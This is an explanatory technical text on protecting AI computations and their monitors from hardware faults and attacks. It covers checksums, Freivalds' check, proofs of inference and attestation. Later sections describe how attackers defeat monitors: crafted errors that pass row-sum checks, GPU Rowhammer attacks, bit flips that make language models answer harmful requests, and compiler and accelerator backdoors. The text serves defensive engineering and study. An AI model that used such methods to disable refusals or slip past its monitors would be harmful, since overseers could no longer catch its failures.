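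Reliability engineers use a simple formula to account for common-cause failures. Let *p* be the probability that a channel, such as one of the two chips, fails on a demand. Let β be the share of its failures whose cause disables the other channel too. The remaining failures of each channel have the probability (1 − β)*p*, and they coincide only by chance. The probability that both channels fail is then

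*P* ≈ (1 − β)²*p*² + β*p*

With *p* = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.01, the first term is about 10⁻⁸ and the second is 10⁻⁶. The two channels therefore fail together about once in a million demands. That is about a hundred times the rate calculated by multiplying their individual failure probabilities, even though 99% of each channel's failures are independent of the other's.

Halving *p* with more reliable chips only halves *P* here, whereas it would cut *P* to a quarter if the failures were independent. Reducing β from 1% to 0.1% brings *P* down to about one in nine million. Removing a shared cause is therefore often more useful than buying a more reliable chip. If both chips run the same faulty program, β for that error is close to 1, and the second chip adds almost no protection.

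The formula assumes two equally reliable channels, but a neural network probably fails far more often than its monitor. Suppose the network proposes something dangerous once in 100 demands and the monitor fails once in 10,000. If 1% of the monitor's failures have a cause that also makes the network dangerous, the two fail together about twice in a million demands. The network proposes dangerous actions so often that half of these joint failures are coincidences, and the shared cause only doubles the risk.

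β is hard to measure because failures that disable two channels at once are rare. Engineers usually estimate it from how well they have separated the channels, and safety standards set rules for this separation. The result is therefore less precise than the formula makes it appear.

### What two chips still share

The most obvious part that a monitor shares with the system it checks is often a sensor. The rover's network and its monitor use the same lidar distances, so a wrong distance causes errors in both, even if the monitor runs on a second chip. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults. Cars with an electronic accelerator have two pedal sensors for this reason, and the controller compares their readings.

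In Mohan and colleagues' prototype, the shared part was a small Arduino controller board, which was easier to overlook. They added it to connect the pendulum to the FPGA, and it carried sensor readings one way and motor commands the other. The network of safeguards on the FPGA could not correct a command that the Arduino changed afterwards.

Two chips may also share a power supply. If the voltage sags, both may miscalculate at the same moment. A separate supply for the monitor helps, as does a circuit that holds both chips in reset while the voltage is too low. If the machine is safe without power, a complete failure of the supply can be harmless, as with a brake that closes by spring force. A partial failure is more dangerous because the chips may keep running but produce wrong results. Chips on the same board can also overheat together.

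Both controllers usually act through the same motor. If the transistor that controls the motor's current fails in the conducting state, the current flows whatever either chip commands. The monitor then needs a second switch, in series with the transistor, to interrupt the current. That switch can only stop the motor, so it doesn't help if a vehicle's steering motor jams and neither the complex function nor the backup function can steer.

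The specification is shared too, and no hardware can correct an error in it. If the engineers wrote down a limit of 50 amperes instead of 5, a perfectly separate monitor would enforce 50. Mohan and colleagues discuss Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged industrial motors by changing their operating frequency. In one case it switched a motor between 2 and 1,604 hertz, when the normal range was 807 to 1,210. They concede that their design would have let these commands through if nobody had given the monitor a rule about motor frequency.

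The backup function can have a similar gap. Engineers often use the same mathematical model of the machine to design the backup function and to calculate when the monitor should switch to it. If the vehicle's brakes are weaker than those in the model, the monitor switches too late and the backup function brakes too weakly.

### One chip or two?

The four remedies can be compared by what they do about the same faults, on the assumption that the parts each one trusts work correctly:

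| Fault | Partitions | Restart | Monitor on second chip | E-Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function sends a dangerous command | covered | covered | covered | covered |
| Its operating system freezes | covered | covered if the restart is quick enough | covered | covered if switching off is safe |
| Main processor miscalculates the monitor's result | not covered | not covered | monitor runs elsewhere | covered if a question exposes the fault |
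| A shared sensor gives a plausible wrong value | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |

The main arguments for using one chip are lower cost, weight and power use. Nesti and colleagues argue that separate computers duplicate hardware, which a small robot may not have room for. Jagtap and colleagues recommend their restart design for cheap connected devices that need to be robust without an additional chip. One chip also allows fast communication. In the rover, more than 99% of messages between the partitions made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less.

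But a single chip has its own drawbacks. The rover's monitor needed two of the four cores, so the network could no longer use them. Both partitions needed network and USB ports, and dividing the ports between them complicated the design and testing. Nesti and colleagues also mention that a hypervisor requires specialised knowledge. Engineers who choose a restart design have to shorten the start-up and may find that the machine has no safe region. Jagtap and colleagues are working on a compromise for multicore chips, in which one core starts the backup function as quickly as possible while the others load the full operating system.

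The argument for two chips is that a miscalculation on one doesn't alter the other. This matters most for silent data corruption, because neither a hypervisor nor a watchdog would detect it. The second chip can also be much smaller, because reduced functions may be enough to keep a system safe after a fault, as *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* points out. A microcontroller that can stop a robot costs far less than a second computer that can run the robot's neural network.

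Many AI models in data centres already run on a different chip from their monitors. The model runs on GPUs, while a simple filter that searches its replies for forbidden content can run on the server's main processor. A GPU that multiplies incorrectly won't affect the filter's comparisons. But the model and the filter may share the driver, the server's memory and the power supply, and some attacks cross from the GPU to the host computer. Moving the filter to another server removes these shared parts but adds a short delay. If the filter is a neural network that runs on the same type of GPU and uses the same numerical library, a design error in the GPU or the library can still affect both the model and the filter.

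If a machine is safe when it stops, a small second chip with its own power supply and a switch in the motor's circuit gives a good deal of protection for little money. A machine that has to keep moving needs much more, because the second chip must be able to control the machine using sensors and actuators that still work after the first chip has failed.

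## Can a result be checked without trusting the hardware that produced it?

A small second chip can switch off a motor, but it can't recompute everything that a neural network calculates on a GPU. It may not need to, because checking a result often takes much less computation than producing it. Most people need several minutes to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but they can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633 in seconds. Such a check works no matter which chip, driver or library produced the result.

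### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A disk may return wrong data, software may make a mistake while copying, and a processor may miscalculate. The network may change or lose packets, and either computer may crash halfway. Designers could strengthen every step, but they would then depend on other people's programs being correct.

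Saltzer and colleagues instead store the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. After the transfer, the receiving computer reads the file back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and returns it to the sender. If the two checksums differ, the program can start the transfer again. The comparison exposes damage from any step between the two calculations.

Checking each step separately can miss errors that occur between the checks. A network at MIT verified a checksum on every link between its gateways, the computers that pass packets from one local network to the next. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes it copied within its memory, where no checksum protected them. The fault damaged source files of an operating system, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts. Similarly, if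 a faulty circuit multiplies 3 by 4 and stores 14, error-correcting memory does not detect the mistake, because it checks only whether the stored value has changed.

Intermediate checks can still save time. Suppose a network loses one packet in 100 and the program resends the whole file after any loss. A 100-packet file then needs 2.7 attempts on average, and a 1,000-packet file needs about 23,000. Resending only the lost packets avoids these repeated attempts, but the program still needs the final comparison to know the file is correct.

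### The black channel

Factories apply the same argument to safety messages, such as a signal that someone has opened a guard door. Ordinary network equipment carries the messages, and designers treat all of it as a "black channel" that they neither inspect nor trust. The standard for this approach is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Industrial communication networks* (IEC 61784-3, 2021).

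The OPC Foundation's *Overview of OPC UA Safety* describes one such scheme, which runs on top of a common industrial communication system. The receiver sends a request with a new number and starts a timer. The sender replies with the data, the same number, its own identifier and a checksum. The receiver accepts the reply only if the number, identifier and checksum are correct and the timer hasn't run out. Only the receiver measures the delay, so the two devices don't need synchronised clocks.

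Together, these measures cover the eight kinds of communication error in the IEC standard:

| What goes wrong | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Bits change | checksum |
| An old message arrives again | number, time limit |
| Messages arrive in the wrong order | number |
| A message disappears | number, time limit |
| A message arrives too late | time limit |
| An extra message appears | number |
| A message from another source looks genuine | number, identifier, checksum |
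| A message goes to the wrong device | identifier |

The receiver discards a faulty message and may request it again. If errors become too frequent, it gives the safety program preset fail-safe values instead of real data, for example a permitted speed of zero. The OPC Foundation requires that a calculated checksum is never zero and that receivers ignore messages made up entirely of zeros, presumably because broken equipment often delivers zeros.

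Because the two ends detect the errors, engineers only have to assess the safety of the ends. The scheme covers electrical interference, failed network hardware and design errors in the network's hardware or software. It doesn't cover forged messages, because anyone can calculate a matching checksum. IEC requires designers to consider separate protection against unauthorised access.

A checksum would have protected the elbow motor if the program had calculated one for the 2-ampere command and the motor controller had checked it, because the controller would have rejected the altered value of 8 amperes. But if a faulty circuit had computed 8 amperes in the first place, the checksum would have been correct for 8. A checksum can't catch that error because a newly calculated number, unlike a copied file, has no original to compare it with.

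### Codes that survive arithmetic

An arithmetic code represents numbers so that correct arithmetic preserves a property that is easy to test. The simplest one multiplies every number by a constant, such as 11. To add 3 and 4, the program adds 33 and 44 and gets 77. It checks that the result is a multiple of 11, then divides by 11 to get 7. If a bit flip turns 77 into 73, the check fails because 73 is not a multiple of 11.

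This code catches any error that flips a single bit, because the flip changes a whole number by a power of two, and no power of two is divisible by 11. If a fault replaces the result with a random number, the error goes undetected about one time in 11. Using 65,521 instead of 11 reduces that to about one time in 65,521.

The plain code misses some errors that defective control logic causes. If the processor subtracts instead of adding, 44 − 33 gives 11, which is a valid code for the wrong answer. If it skips the operation and leaves a zero, the check also passes, because 0 is a multiple of 11. This gap is serious because half of the wrong values in the GPU simulation by Tung and colleagues were zeros.

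Designers can close this gap by giving each variable its own small remainder. Suppose they store 3 as 33 + 1 = 34 and 4 as 44 + 2 = 46. The sum is 80, which leaves the expected remainder of 1 + 2 = 3 when divided by 11. Subtracting 34 from 46 instead gives 12, with a remainder of 1. Skipping the operation gives 0, with a remainder of 0, and adding the first number to itself gives 68, with a remainder of 2. The program detects all three errors because none of them leaves a remainder of 3.

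The codes make every number longer and add instructions to every operation. They also need exact arithmetic, but neural networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, and rounding would corrupt the remainders.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of matrix multiplications. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a cheap way to check one in 1977. To test whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, the checker picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and tests whether

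*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

The brackets matter because they let the checker multiply matrices only by vectors, not by other matrices. Let *A* = [1 2; 3 4] and *B* = [5 6; 7 8], where semicolons separate rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but suppose a faulty chip returns [19 22; 43 54].

With *r* = (1, 1), *Br* is (11, 15) and *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93). The chip's product gives *Cr* = (41, 97), so the check detects the error. With *r* = (1, 0), *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are both (19, 43), and the check misses the error because the zero removes the second column of *C*, which contains the wrong entry.

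Of the four possible vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose this error and the other two miss it. For any wrong product, a random vector misses the error with a probability of at most one half. To see why, suppose an entry of *C* is wrong and the checker has chosen all of *r* except the number that multiplies that entry's column. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in the entry's row, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two choices. After *k* independent vectors, the probability of missing the error is at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for *k* = 20.

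Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in the usual way takes *n*³ multiplications, and each check takes at most 3*n*². For *n* = 4,096, one check needs about 1/1,365 of the work, and 20 checks need about 1.5%.

### Checksums built into the multiplication

Huang and Abraham proposed a similar method in 1984, called algorithm-based fault tolerance. It uses a vector of ones instead of a random vector, so the check compares row sums. In exact arithmetic, the check always exposes a single wrong entry, but it misses errors that cancel within a row. This is usually acceptable for hardware faults, because their errors aren't chosen to cancel.

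*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) also describes how to find and correct the wrong entry. The program attaches two extra columns to *B*. One contains the row sums, here 11 and 15. The other contains sums that count the first entry once and the second twice, here 17 and 23. After the multiplication, the extra columns give 93 and 143 as the expected sums for the second row of the product. The faulty row (43, 54) gives 97 and 151 instead. The differences are −4 and −8, and their ratio of 2 shows that the error is in the second column. Adding −4 to 54 restores the correct value, 50.

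This correction assumes one error per row. If the first and third entries of a longer row are both too large by 4, the differences are −8 and −16. The ratio is again 2, so the program changes the second entry, which was correct. On a defective GPU, Lei and colleagues found errors mostly in runs of four, so repeating the multiplication on other hardware is safer than correcting it this way.

In practice, the checks add more overhead than the number of multiplications suggests. Gao and colleagues measured an average overhead of 12% on Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. They put the overhead of duplicating the work at more than 200%, rather than the expected 100%, perhaps because comparing the results adds memory traffic. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) explains that a language model generating text already spends much of its time waiting for memory, and checksums add more memory accesses. Engineers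 would also have to rewrite many GPU programs. The paper's method therefore protects only some of the matrix products, chiefly those whose output is no larger than their input, and relies partly on the model's tolerance of errors elsewhere.

Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how strongly words influence one another. It needs a modified check because it performs other operations between its matrix products. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) derives a checksum for attention that is calculated alongside the result, in hardware built for FlashAttention, a common attention method.

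Xia and colleagues tested ATTNChecker, another scheme for protecting attention, on two small models. It slowed training by 7.65% for Llama 3.2-1B and 36.7% for Qwen3-0.6B. When each fault corrupted ten numbers, the Llama model's perplexity rose by 4.07 with ATTNChecker and by 4.04 without any protection. ATTNChecker corrects only extreme errors in attention, and the test also corrupted other parts of the model.

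### Errors that hide in the rounding

Rounding usually makes the two sides of the check differ slightly, even on healthy hardware. The program therefore raises an alarm only when the difference exceeds a tolerance. If the tolerance is too small, healthy chips trigger false alarms, and if it is too large, real errors go undetected.

The traditional tolerance formula multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the size of one rounding error, and it is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) gives a result of 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 32 in bfloat16, so the formula provides no usable tolerance in bfloat16.

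Khosla measured the rounding instead. He multiplied 20,000 pairs of random matrices in bfloat16 on one NVIDIA T4 GPU and recorded the differences in about 80 million rows. From the largest ones he extrapolated a tolerance that should cause one false alarm in a million multiplications. He then flipped single bits in finished products and counted how many the check caught:

| Flipped bit | Share caught |
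|---|---|
| Four upper exponent bits | 83% |
| Four lower exponent bits | 69% |
| Sign bit | 78% |
| Four upper fraction bits | 5% |
| Three lowest fraction bits | 0% |

Before collecting any data, Khosla had set a target of 90% for the exponent bits. The check reached 76% and failed.

The size of the matrices explains much of this. In Khosla's products, the check tolerates an error of about 13 in the sum of a row of 4,096 entries, which are typically around 21 in magnitude. It therefore catches a sign flip in an entry of 21, which changes the row sum by 42, but misses one in an entry of 5, which changes the sum by only 10. The share of sign flips caught stayed between 73% and 81% for sums of 512 to 8,192 terms, although Khosla had expected longer sums to hide more errors. The tolerance, measured separately for each length, changed in step with the errors.

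Gao and colleagues report catching 100% of flips in the four highest exponent bits, with smaller matrices and a different tolerance. The direction of the flips may partly explain why their results differ from Khosla's. A flip that enlarges a number can produce a huge error, while a flip that shrinks it produces an error no larger than the number itself, which can fall within the tolerance and go undetected.

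The right tolerance also depends on the device. For 32-bit products of 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, Gao and colleagues' recommended values imply a tolerance about seven times larger on the Ascend chip than on NVIDIA's H100. They suggest measuring each new type of hardware once and adding a 20% margin. Their tolerances produced no false alarms in tests with 111 weight matrices from LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights.

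Checking a result before it is rounded allows a much smaller tolerance. GPUs usually add up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic and round only the final result to 16 bits. Gao and colleagues estimate that a check before this rounding can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller. This check requires changing the GPU program itself, and it can't catch an error that occurs afterwards, while the chip rounds or stores the result.

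A carelessly written check can miss even very large errors. Khosla found that some bit flips made the difference infinite or undefined, so his program's comparison with the tolerance returned "false" and raised no alarm. In one set of tests, this mistake hid up to 14 percentage points of detections. The program has to treat any result that isn't an ordinary number as an error.

Results from real defects are less encouraging than those from flipped bits. According to Khosla, the Amazon researchers who studied faulty production machines also tried checksums, which missed the corruption on 14 of 15 machines. They think the errors were small enough to pass as rounding. They ran the test in 32-bit arithmetic because bfloat16 had caused false alarms on healthy machines. The 32-bit test may have used different circuits from the ones that fail during normal training, so the result may understate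 what a well-calibrated bfloat16 check could do. It is still the only evidence here from hardware that broke by itself, and it suggests using checksums as a first filter that takes little compute.

Many of the hidden errors may be as harmless as the fraction-bit flips Altenbernd and colleagues tested. But a defect that pushes thousands of results slightly in the same direction could do more damage than random flips of the same size.

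### Doing the work twice

Repeating a calculation on the same chip in the same order should give exactly the same bits, so the two results can be compared without any tolerance. TrainSDC checks the queries and keys this way, using 128-bit fingerprints. Half of each fingerprint combines the numbers with a bitwise operation in which two identical errors can cancel. The other half mixes in each number's position to make such cancellation less likely, which is useful because real GPU defects often repeat an error at regular intervals.

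Lasting defects can escape this check, but repeating the calculation on a second device of the same type exposes most of them. If the order of calculation is fixed, the two devices' results should still match exactly.

Checking a result by repeating every calculation requires a second device or halves the speed. Xia and colleagues mention SpareTrain, a 2026 system that duplicates all the calculations of a training step. It reduces the overhead by using time when the GPUs would otherwise be idle and by reusing calculations that many training programs already repeat to save memory.

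Engineers can also repeat only a sample of the computation. Suppose a defective GPU corrupts one training step in ten, and a second GPU repeats one step in 100, chosen at random. Each step has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the defect, so engineers find it after 1,000 steps on average, or just under three hours at 10 seconds per step. A fault that corrupts only a single step goes undetected 99% of the time.

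Two devices of the same type share their design errors. A GPU from another manufacturer could expose these errors, but it rounds differently and may therefore produce a different text. The checker can instead give the second GPU the text that the first one produced. At each position, the second GPU scores the possible next tokens and checks that the chosen token has the highest score or almost the highest. This is faster than generating the text again because the GPU can process all positions at once. The check misses a fault that swaps two nearly tied tokens, but rounding on healthy hardware can cause the same swap.

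### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A customer who receives an answer over the internet may have neither the model nor a GPU. A cryptographic proof of inference is a short piece of data that lets the customer check that a particular model produced the answer.

The operator first publishes a commitment, which acts as a fingerprint and ties the operator to one set of weights. The proof system then expresses the network's calculation as equations between polynomials and tests them at random points, much as Freivalds' check tests a matrix product with a random vector. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points. If the checker picks one of 2 × 10¹⁸ possible points, a false equation has at most a 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ probability of passing. A hardware fault in the operator's data centre would almost certainly make the proof invalid, so the customer would reject the answer.

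Producing the proof takes far longer than producing the answer. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) report in *zkLLM* that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion weights took up to 15 minutes. A GPU computes the same pass in about a second at most. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Qu and colleagues (2025) report in *zkGPT* that proving a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model, took less than 25 seconds. Proving is too slow for a robot and too expensive for most chatbot replies, but it could be acceptable for an occasional important decision.

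These systems avoid tolerances by converting the model to whole numbers. The proof is exact, but it applies to the converted model, whose answers can differ slightly from the original's.

### Wrong inputs, late results and the checker's own hardware

A wrong product can still pass Freivalds' check if a fault corrupted an input before the multiplication. Suppose a flipped bit changes the last entry of *B* from 8 to 9. The chip then correctly computes [19 24; 43 54]. With *r* = (1, 1), both sides of the check are (43, 97), so the same 54 that failed earlier now passes. A finished model's weights no longer change, so engineers can calculate the row sums of *B* once, while they know the weights are intact, and store them. The stored sums, 11 and 15, give (41, 93) instead of (43, 97), and this mismatch exposes the altered weight.

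These methods check whether a computation was done correctly, not whether the model's answer is right. If a model recommends the wrong dose of a medicine because of a mistake in its training data, the arithmetic is still correct and every check passes. A cryptographic proof shows only that the operator used the weights it had committed to, even if those weights belong to a dangerous model. Attestation instead shows which firmware and configuration a device has loaded.

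The checks also don't ensure that a result arrives on time. A correct steering angle passes Freivalds' check even if it arrives a second late, and repeating a failed calculation adds more delay. The receiver can detect a late message using the black channel's time limit, but it can then only switch to its fail-safe values.

The checker also needs working hardware, because a fault that changes the outcome of the final comparison can make the program accept a wrong product. This trusted hardware can be much smaller than a GPU, since checking a 4,096-by-4,096 product once takes less than a thousandth of the arithmetic needed to compute it. Two simple processors that run the same program and compare their results could perform the check.

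The checker still has to read the three matrices, which take up about 100 megabytes in a 16-bit format. Transferring them over a 50-gigabyte-per-second connection takes 2 milliseconds, whereas a modern data-centre GPU can finish the multiplication in well under 1 millisecond. Engineers therefore have a strong reason to run the check on the same GPU, where a defect may affect both the product and the check, or to send only a sample of the products to a separate processor.

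## What changes when someone attacks the layer below the monitor?

Many of the checks described so far work because hardware faults are accidental. A defective GPU's errors rarely cancel in a checksum, and two separate chips seldom fail at the same moment, but an attacker can cause both.

Let *p*(*e*) be the probability of an error *e*, and let *m*(*e*) be 1 if the monitor misses that error and 0 if it catches it. The probability that an accidental error gets past the monitor is

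Σ *p*(*e*) *m*(*e*)

An attacker who can produce any error can choose the one the monitor is most likely to miss, so only the largest value of *m*(*e*) matters. That value is 1 if the monitor misses even one harmful error. A monitor that catches 99.9% of random errors may therefore catch none of the errors an attacker produces.

An attacker can get past the row sums that programs use to check a matrix product. If the correct row is (43, 50), the attacker can replace it with (47, 46), which also adds up to 93, so the check passes every time. Freivalds' check is harder to get past because it uses random vectors. Two of the four possible vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), expose this change, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which one the checker will pick. With enough vectors, even the best-chosen error almost never gets through.

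This holds only while the attacker can't read the vectors early or change the result of the comparison. A checker on the same computer is safe only if the attacker can't get from the GPU to the rest of the machine. In 2026, researchers showed that an attacker can do so on some graphics cards.

### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. If a program reads one row of cells often enough in a short time, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write. Researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory since 2014.

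In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to produce Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. They flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested. Their attacker runs ordinary programs, without special privileges, on a card shared with the victim, and the card's error-correcting memory (ECC) is off. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. They report drops of 56% to 80% across five well-known classifiers.

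A random flip during a computation affects only one image, but the attacker's flip stays in the weight and spoils nearly every later answer.

GPUHammer damaged only data on the card. In April 2026, two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, let an ordinary GPU program read and write the main computer's memory. Tom's Hardware reports that the GeForge team flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000, and that most of the 25 GDDR6 cards tested were vulnerable.

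Both attacks require the computer's IOMMU to be off. This hardware unit restricts which parts of main memory a device may access. It is off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), so many owners would have had to turn it on themselves.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) then took over a computer with its IOMMU turned on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to the areas of main memory where it exchanges data with the driver. The driver trusted that data, so a corrupted GPU could make it act on false values. The researchers got a root shell, which gives its user control of the whole operating system. The attack succeeded even though the IOMMU worked as designed, because the trusted base also included the driver.

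They also reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to zero by altering the code of NVIDIA's matrix library in the GPU's memory. They left the models unchanged, so an engineer who compared the weights with a stored fingerprint would have found them intact.

Such a collapse is easy to notice, and an attacker may want something less obvious. *PrisonBreak*, by Coalson and colleagues, describes flipping at most 25 bits to make language models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. The replies are still fluent, so a check for gibberish would pass them. A filter for harmful content could still stop them, unless the attacker has compromised it too.

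### How an attack got past error correction

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA urged customers to switch on ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). This was reasonable advice at the time, because the Toronto researchers had seen only single-bit flips, which ECC corrects. But the GDDRHammer researchers warned that ECC could only slow such attacks, according to Sims in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*.

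Lin, Qu and colleagues confirmed this in *GPUThor* (August 2026). With ECC off, they flipped about 72,000 to 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. On the A6000, that was about 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer had produced.

Simple probability explains why the number of flips matters so much. The researchers assume that ECC protects memory in blocks of 16 bytes, so only flips in the same block can overwhelm it. Three of them can even mislead it into "correcting" the block to a wrong value. If *n* flips land at random on *N* blocks, the number of blocks hit twice is about

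*n*² / 2*N*

GPUHammer found two flips per bank (a section of memory). The chance that both would hit the same block is about one in eight million. On the A5000, GPUThor produced about 23,600 flips per bank, and the published figures imply that each bank has about 4.2 million blocks. The formula predicts 66 double flips per bank, or about 265 in the four banks tested. GPUThor found 306. It also found two triple flips, compared with a predicted value of about 0.5.

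The attackers caused so many single bit flips that two often landed in the same block, so they didn't need a way to aim them. ECC is dependable against radiation because two accidental flips almost never land in the same block, but an attacker can raise the flip rate until they do.

Lin and colleagues could test the attack with ECC enabled only on their A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other cards didn't offer the setting. On the A6000, they found 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, 26 of which were suitable for a takeover. They also found one suitable error that ECC didn't detect. The search took four days, and gaining access to the memory then took less than two minutes.

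The undetected error gave the attackers control of the host computer even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors also gave them control, but only with the IOMMU off. ECC detected those errors correctly, but the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an uncorrectable error, and the final steps of the takeover needed less than one millisecond. The shutdown came too late, as the braking did on the robot with the slow driver.

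The five attacks compare as follows. The flip counts come from the papers on each attack, as Lin and colleagues collected them, and all refer to an A6000 with ECC off:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | ECC during the attack | IOMMU during the attack | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | off | not relevant | ruined a model's accuracy |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | off | off | control of the host |
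| GeForge | 18 | off | off | control of the host |
| GPUBreach | 45 | off | on | control of the host |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | on | on | control of the host |

More flips also make an attack faster. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, a takeover that would need 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's technique needs 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

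An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier task. With ECC on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour under attack, and recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes, so the card could be out of service for up to a quarter of the time. The attack could also make the card's own diagnostics report it as defective within 18 hours. An operator might well return it to the manufacturer as worn out without suspecting an attack.

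### Which cards are at risk, and what NVIDIA advises

The successful attacks were all on cards with GDDR6 memory, which is common in workstations and some rented servers. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the memory in most GPUs that train large models, or on those with GDDR6X or a newer generation of GDDR6. Tom's Hardware reports that cards with GDDR7 also withstood the April 2026 attacks.

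This doesn't prove that these memory types are immune. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests that flipped bits in HBM2 and measured how many accesses it took. GPUs with HBM also have defences that the researchers would first have to defeat. Server GPUs from the A100's generation onward confine an error to the program it affects, which makes crashes less disruptive. But they use the same class of ECC, so Lin and colleagues expect that a triple flip, if someone managed to cause one, would allow a takeover there too.

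In August 2026, NVIDIA published new advice for GPU owners, which OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, summarises. NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together and not treating a driver update or ECC alone as a complete solution. It also recommends using its data-centre products where security matters more, reviewing who shares each GPU, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets.

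Watching error counts is a form of runtime monitoring for Rowhammer, and a sudden rise in corrected errors would be a good warning. But Lin and colleagues point out that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising. They also note that the mechanism that retires damaged memory responds only to errors that ECC detects, so a triple flip that fools ECC won't trigger it. An ordinary program can read the corrected-error counter too, so an attacker can see the same count as the administrator.

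Many owners also have a reason to leave ECC off, because enabling it on the A6000 slows some work by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory. While preparing GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

Lin and colleagues will present GPUThor at a conference in The Hague in November 2026, and The Next Web reports that they will release the attack code on 15 November. When Sims wrote in the spring, nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack on GPUs outside research. Publishing the code will make such an attack easier, and a full fix requires new memory hardware.

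### A clean model on a tampered machine

Someone who can alter a product before delivery doesn't need to flip bits later. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the basic problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers normally use the old version of a compiler to compile the new one. Thompson explained how to make two alterations to a compiler. The first makes it add a secret password when it compiles the program that checks passwords. The second makes it add both alterations to any compiler it compiles.

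The attacker can then restore the compiler's original source code. Anyone who reads the code will find nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the altered one inherits the changes. Thompson warned that such changes are harder to detect at lower levels of the machine.

AI developers depend on compilers in the same way, because a compiler turns the model file into instructions for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford and colleagues inserted a backdoor during compilation, which is a hidden function activated by a secret trigger. The training data and the model file do not contain the backdoor. The compiled model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, then gives the answer the attacker chose.

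*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, by Chen, Peng and colleagues, describes an attack that works without modifying the compiler. The researchers prepared models in which the backdoor trigger had no effect before compilation but worked afterwards, because of the small numerical differences that an ordinary compiler introduces. An inspector could therefore test the model file, check that the compiler was genuine and still miss the backdoor.

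The chip itself can also hold the backdoor. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke and colleagues altered a commercial AI accelerator that was running a traffic-sign classifier. When the accelerator detected this model, it replaced 30 of the model's weights (0.069%) with the attacker's values. The alteration enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and didn't slow it down. It didn't change the model file or any software outside the accelerator.

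A monitor in the car would have little evidence of the attack. The classifier might report a stop sign as a speed limit, which is a normal output. A detector for unfamiliar images might flag an odd-looking trigger, but an attacker can choose an inconspicuous one. Tests before delivery would show normal accuracy because the testers don't know the trigger.

Checks that tie the result to the original weights are more promising. Freivalds' check with stored row sums, run on a different chip, should expose replaced weights. A cryptographic proof of inference would also fail to verify if the weights had been replaced. Neither helps against *ImpNet* unless it starts from the original model rather than the compiled one.

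Engineers can also compare two toolchains that are unlikely to contain the same alteration. David A. Wheeler developed a method of doing this for Thompson's case, called diverse double-compiling. Engineers compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the resulting program to compile the same source code again. They compare the result bit by bit with the suspect compiler's own output from that source code. If the source code is clean and the second compiler has no matching backdoor, a difference reveals the alteration. The method requires compilers that always produce the same output from the same input.

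Comparing an AI model's results across different chips is less exact because the chips round differently. If engineers repeat only a small sample of the calculations, they will probably miss an attacker who needs to use the trigger only once.

### What attestation can establish

At a minimum, an operator wants to know that a machine is running the firmware it is supposed to run. Attestation provides a signed report for checking this, and the process begins when the machine starts.

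The first code to run is stored in the chip in a form that nobody can change later. Before it hands over to the next program, it calculates a fingerprint of that program, called a measurement. The next program measures the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. A security chip combines the measurements in a register. If *R* is the register's value and *H* a function that computes fingerprints, each new program changes the register to

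*R* ← *H*(*R*, *H*(program))

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program that starts late cannot erase the measurement that reveals it.

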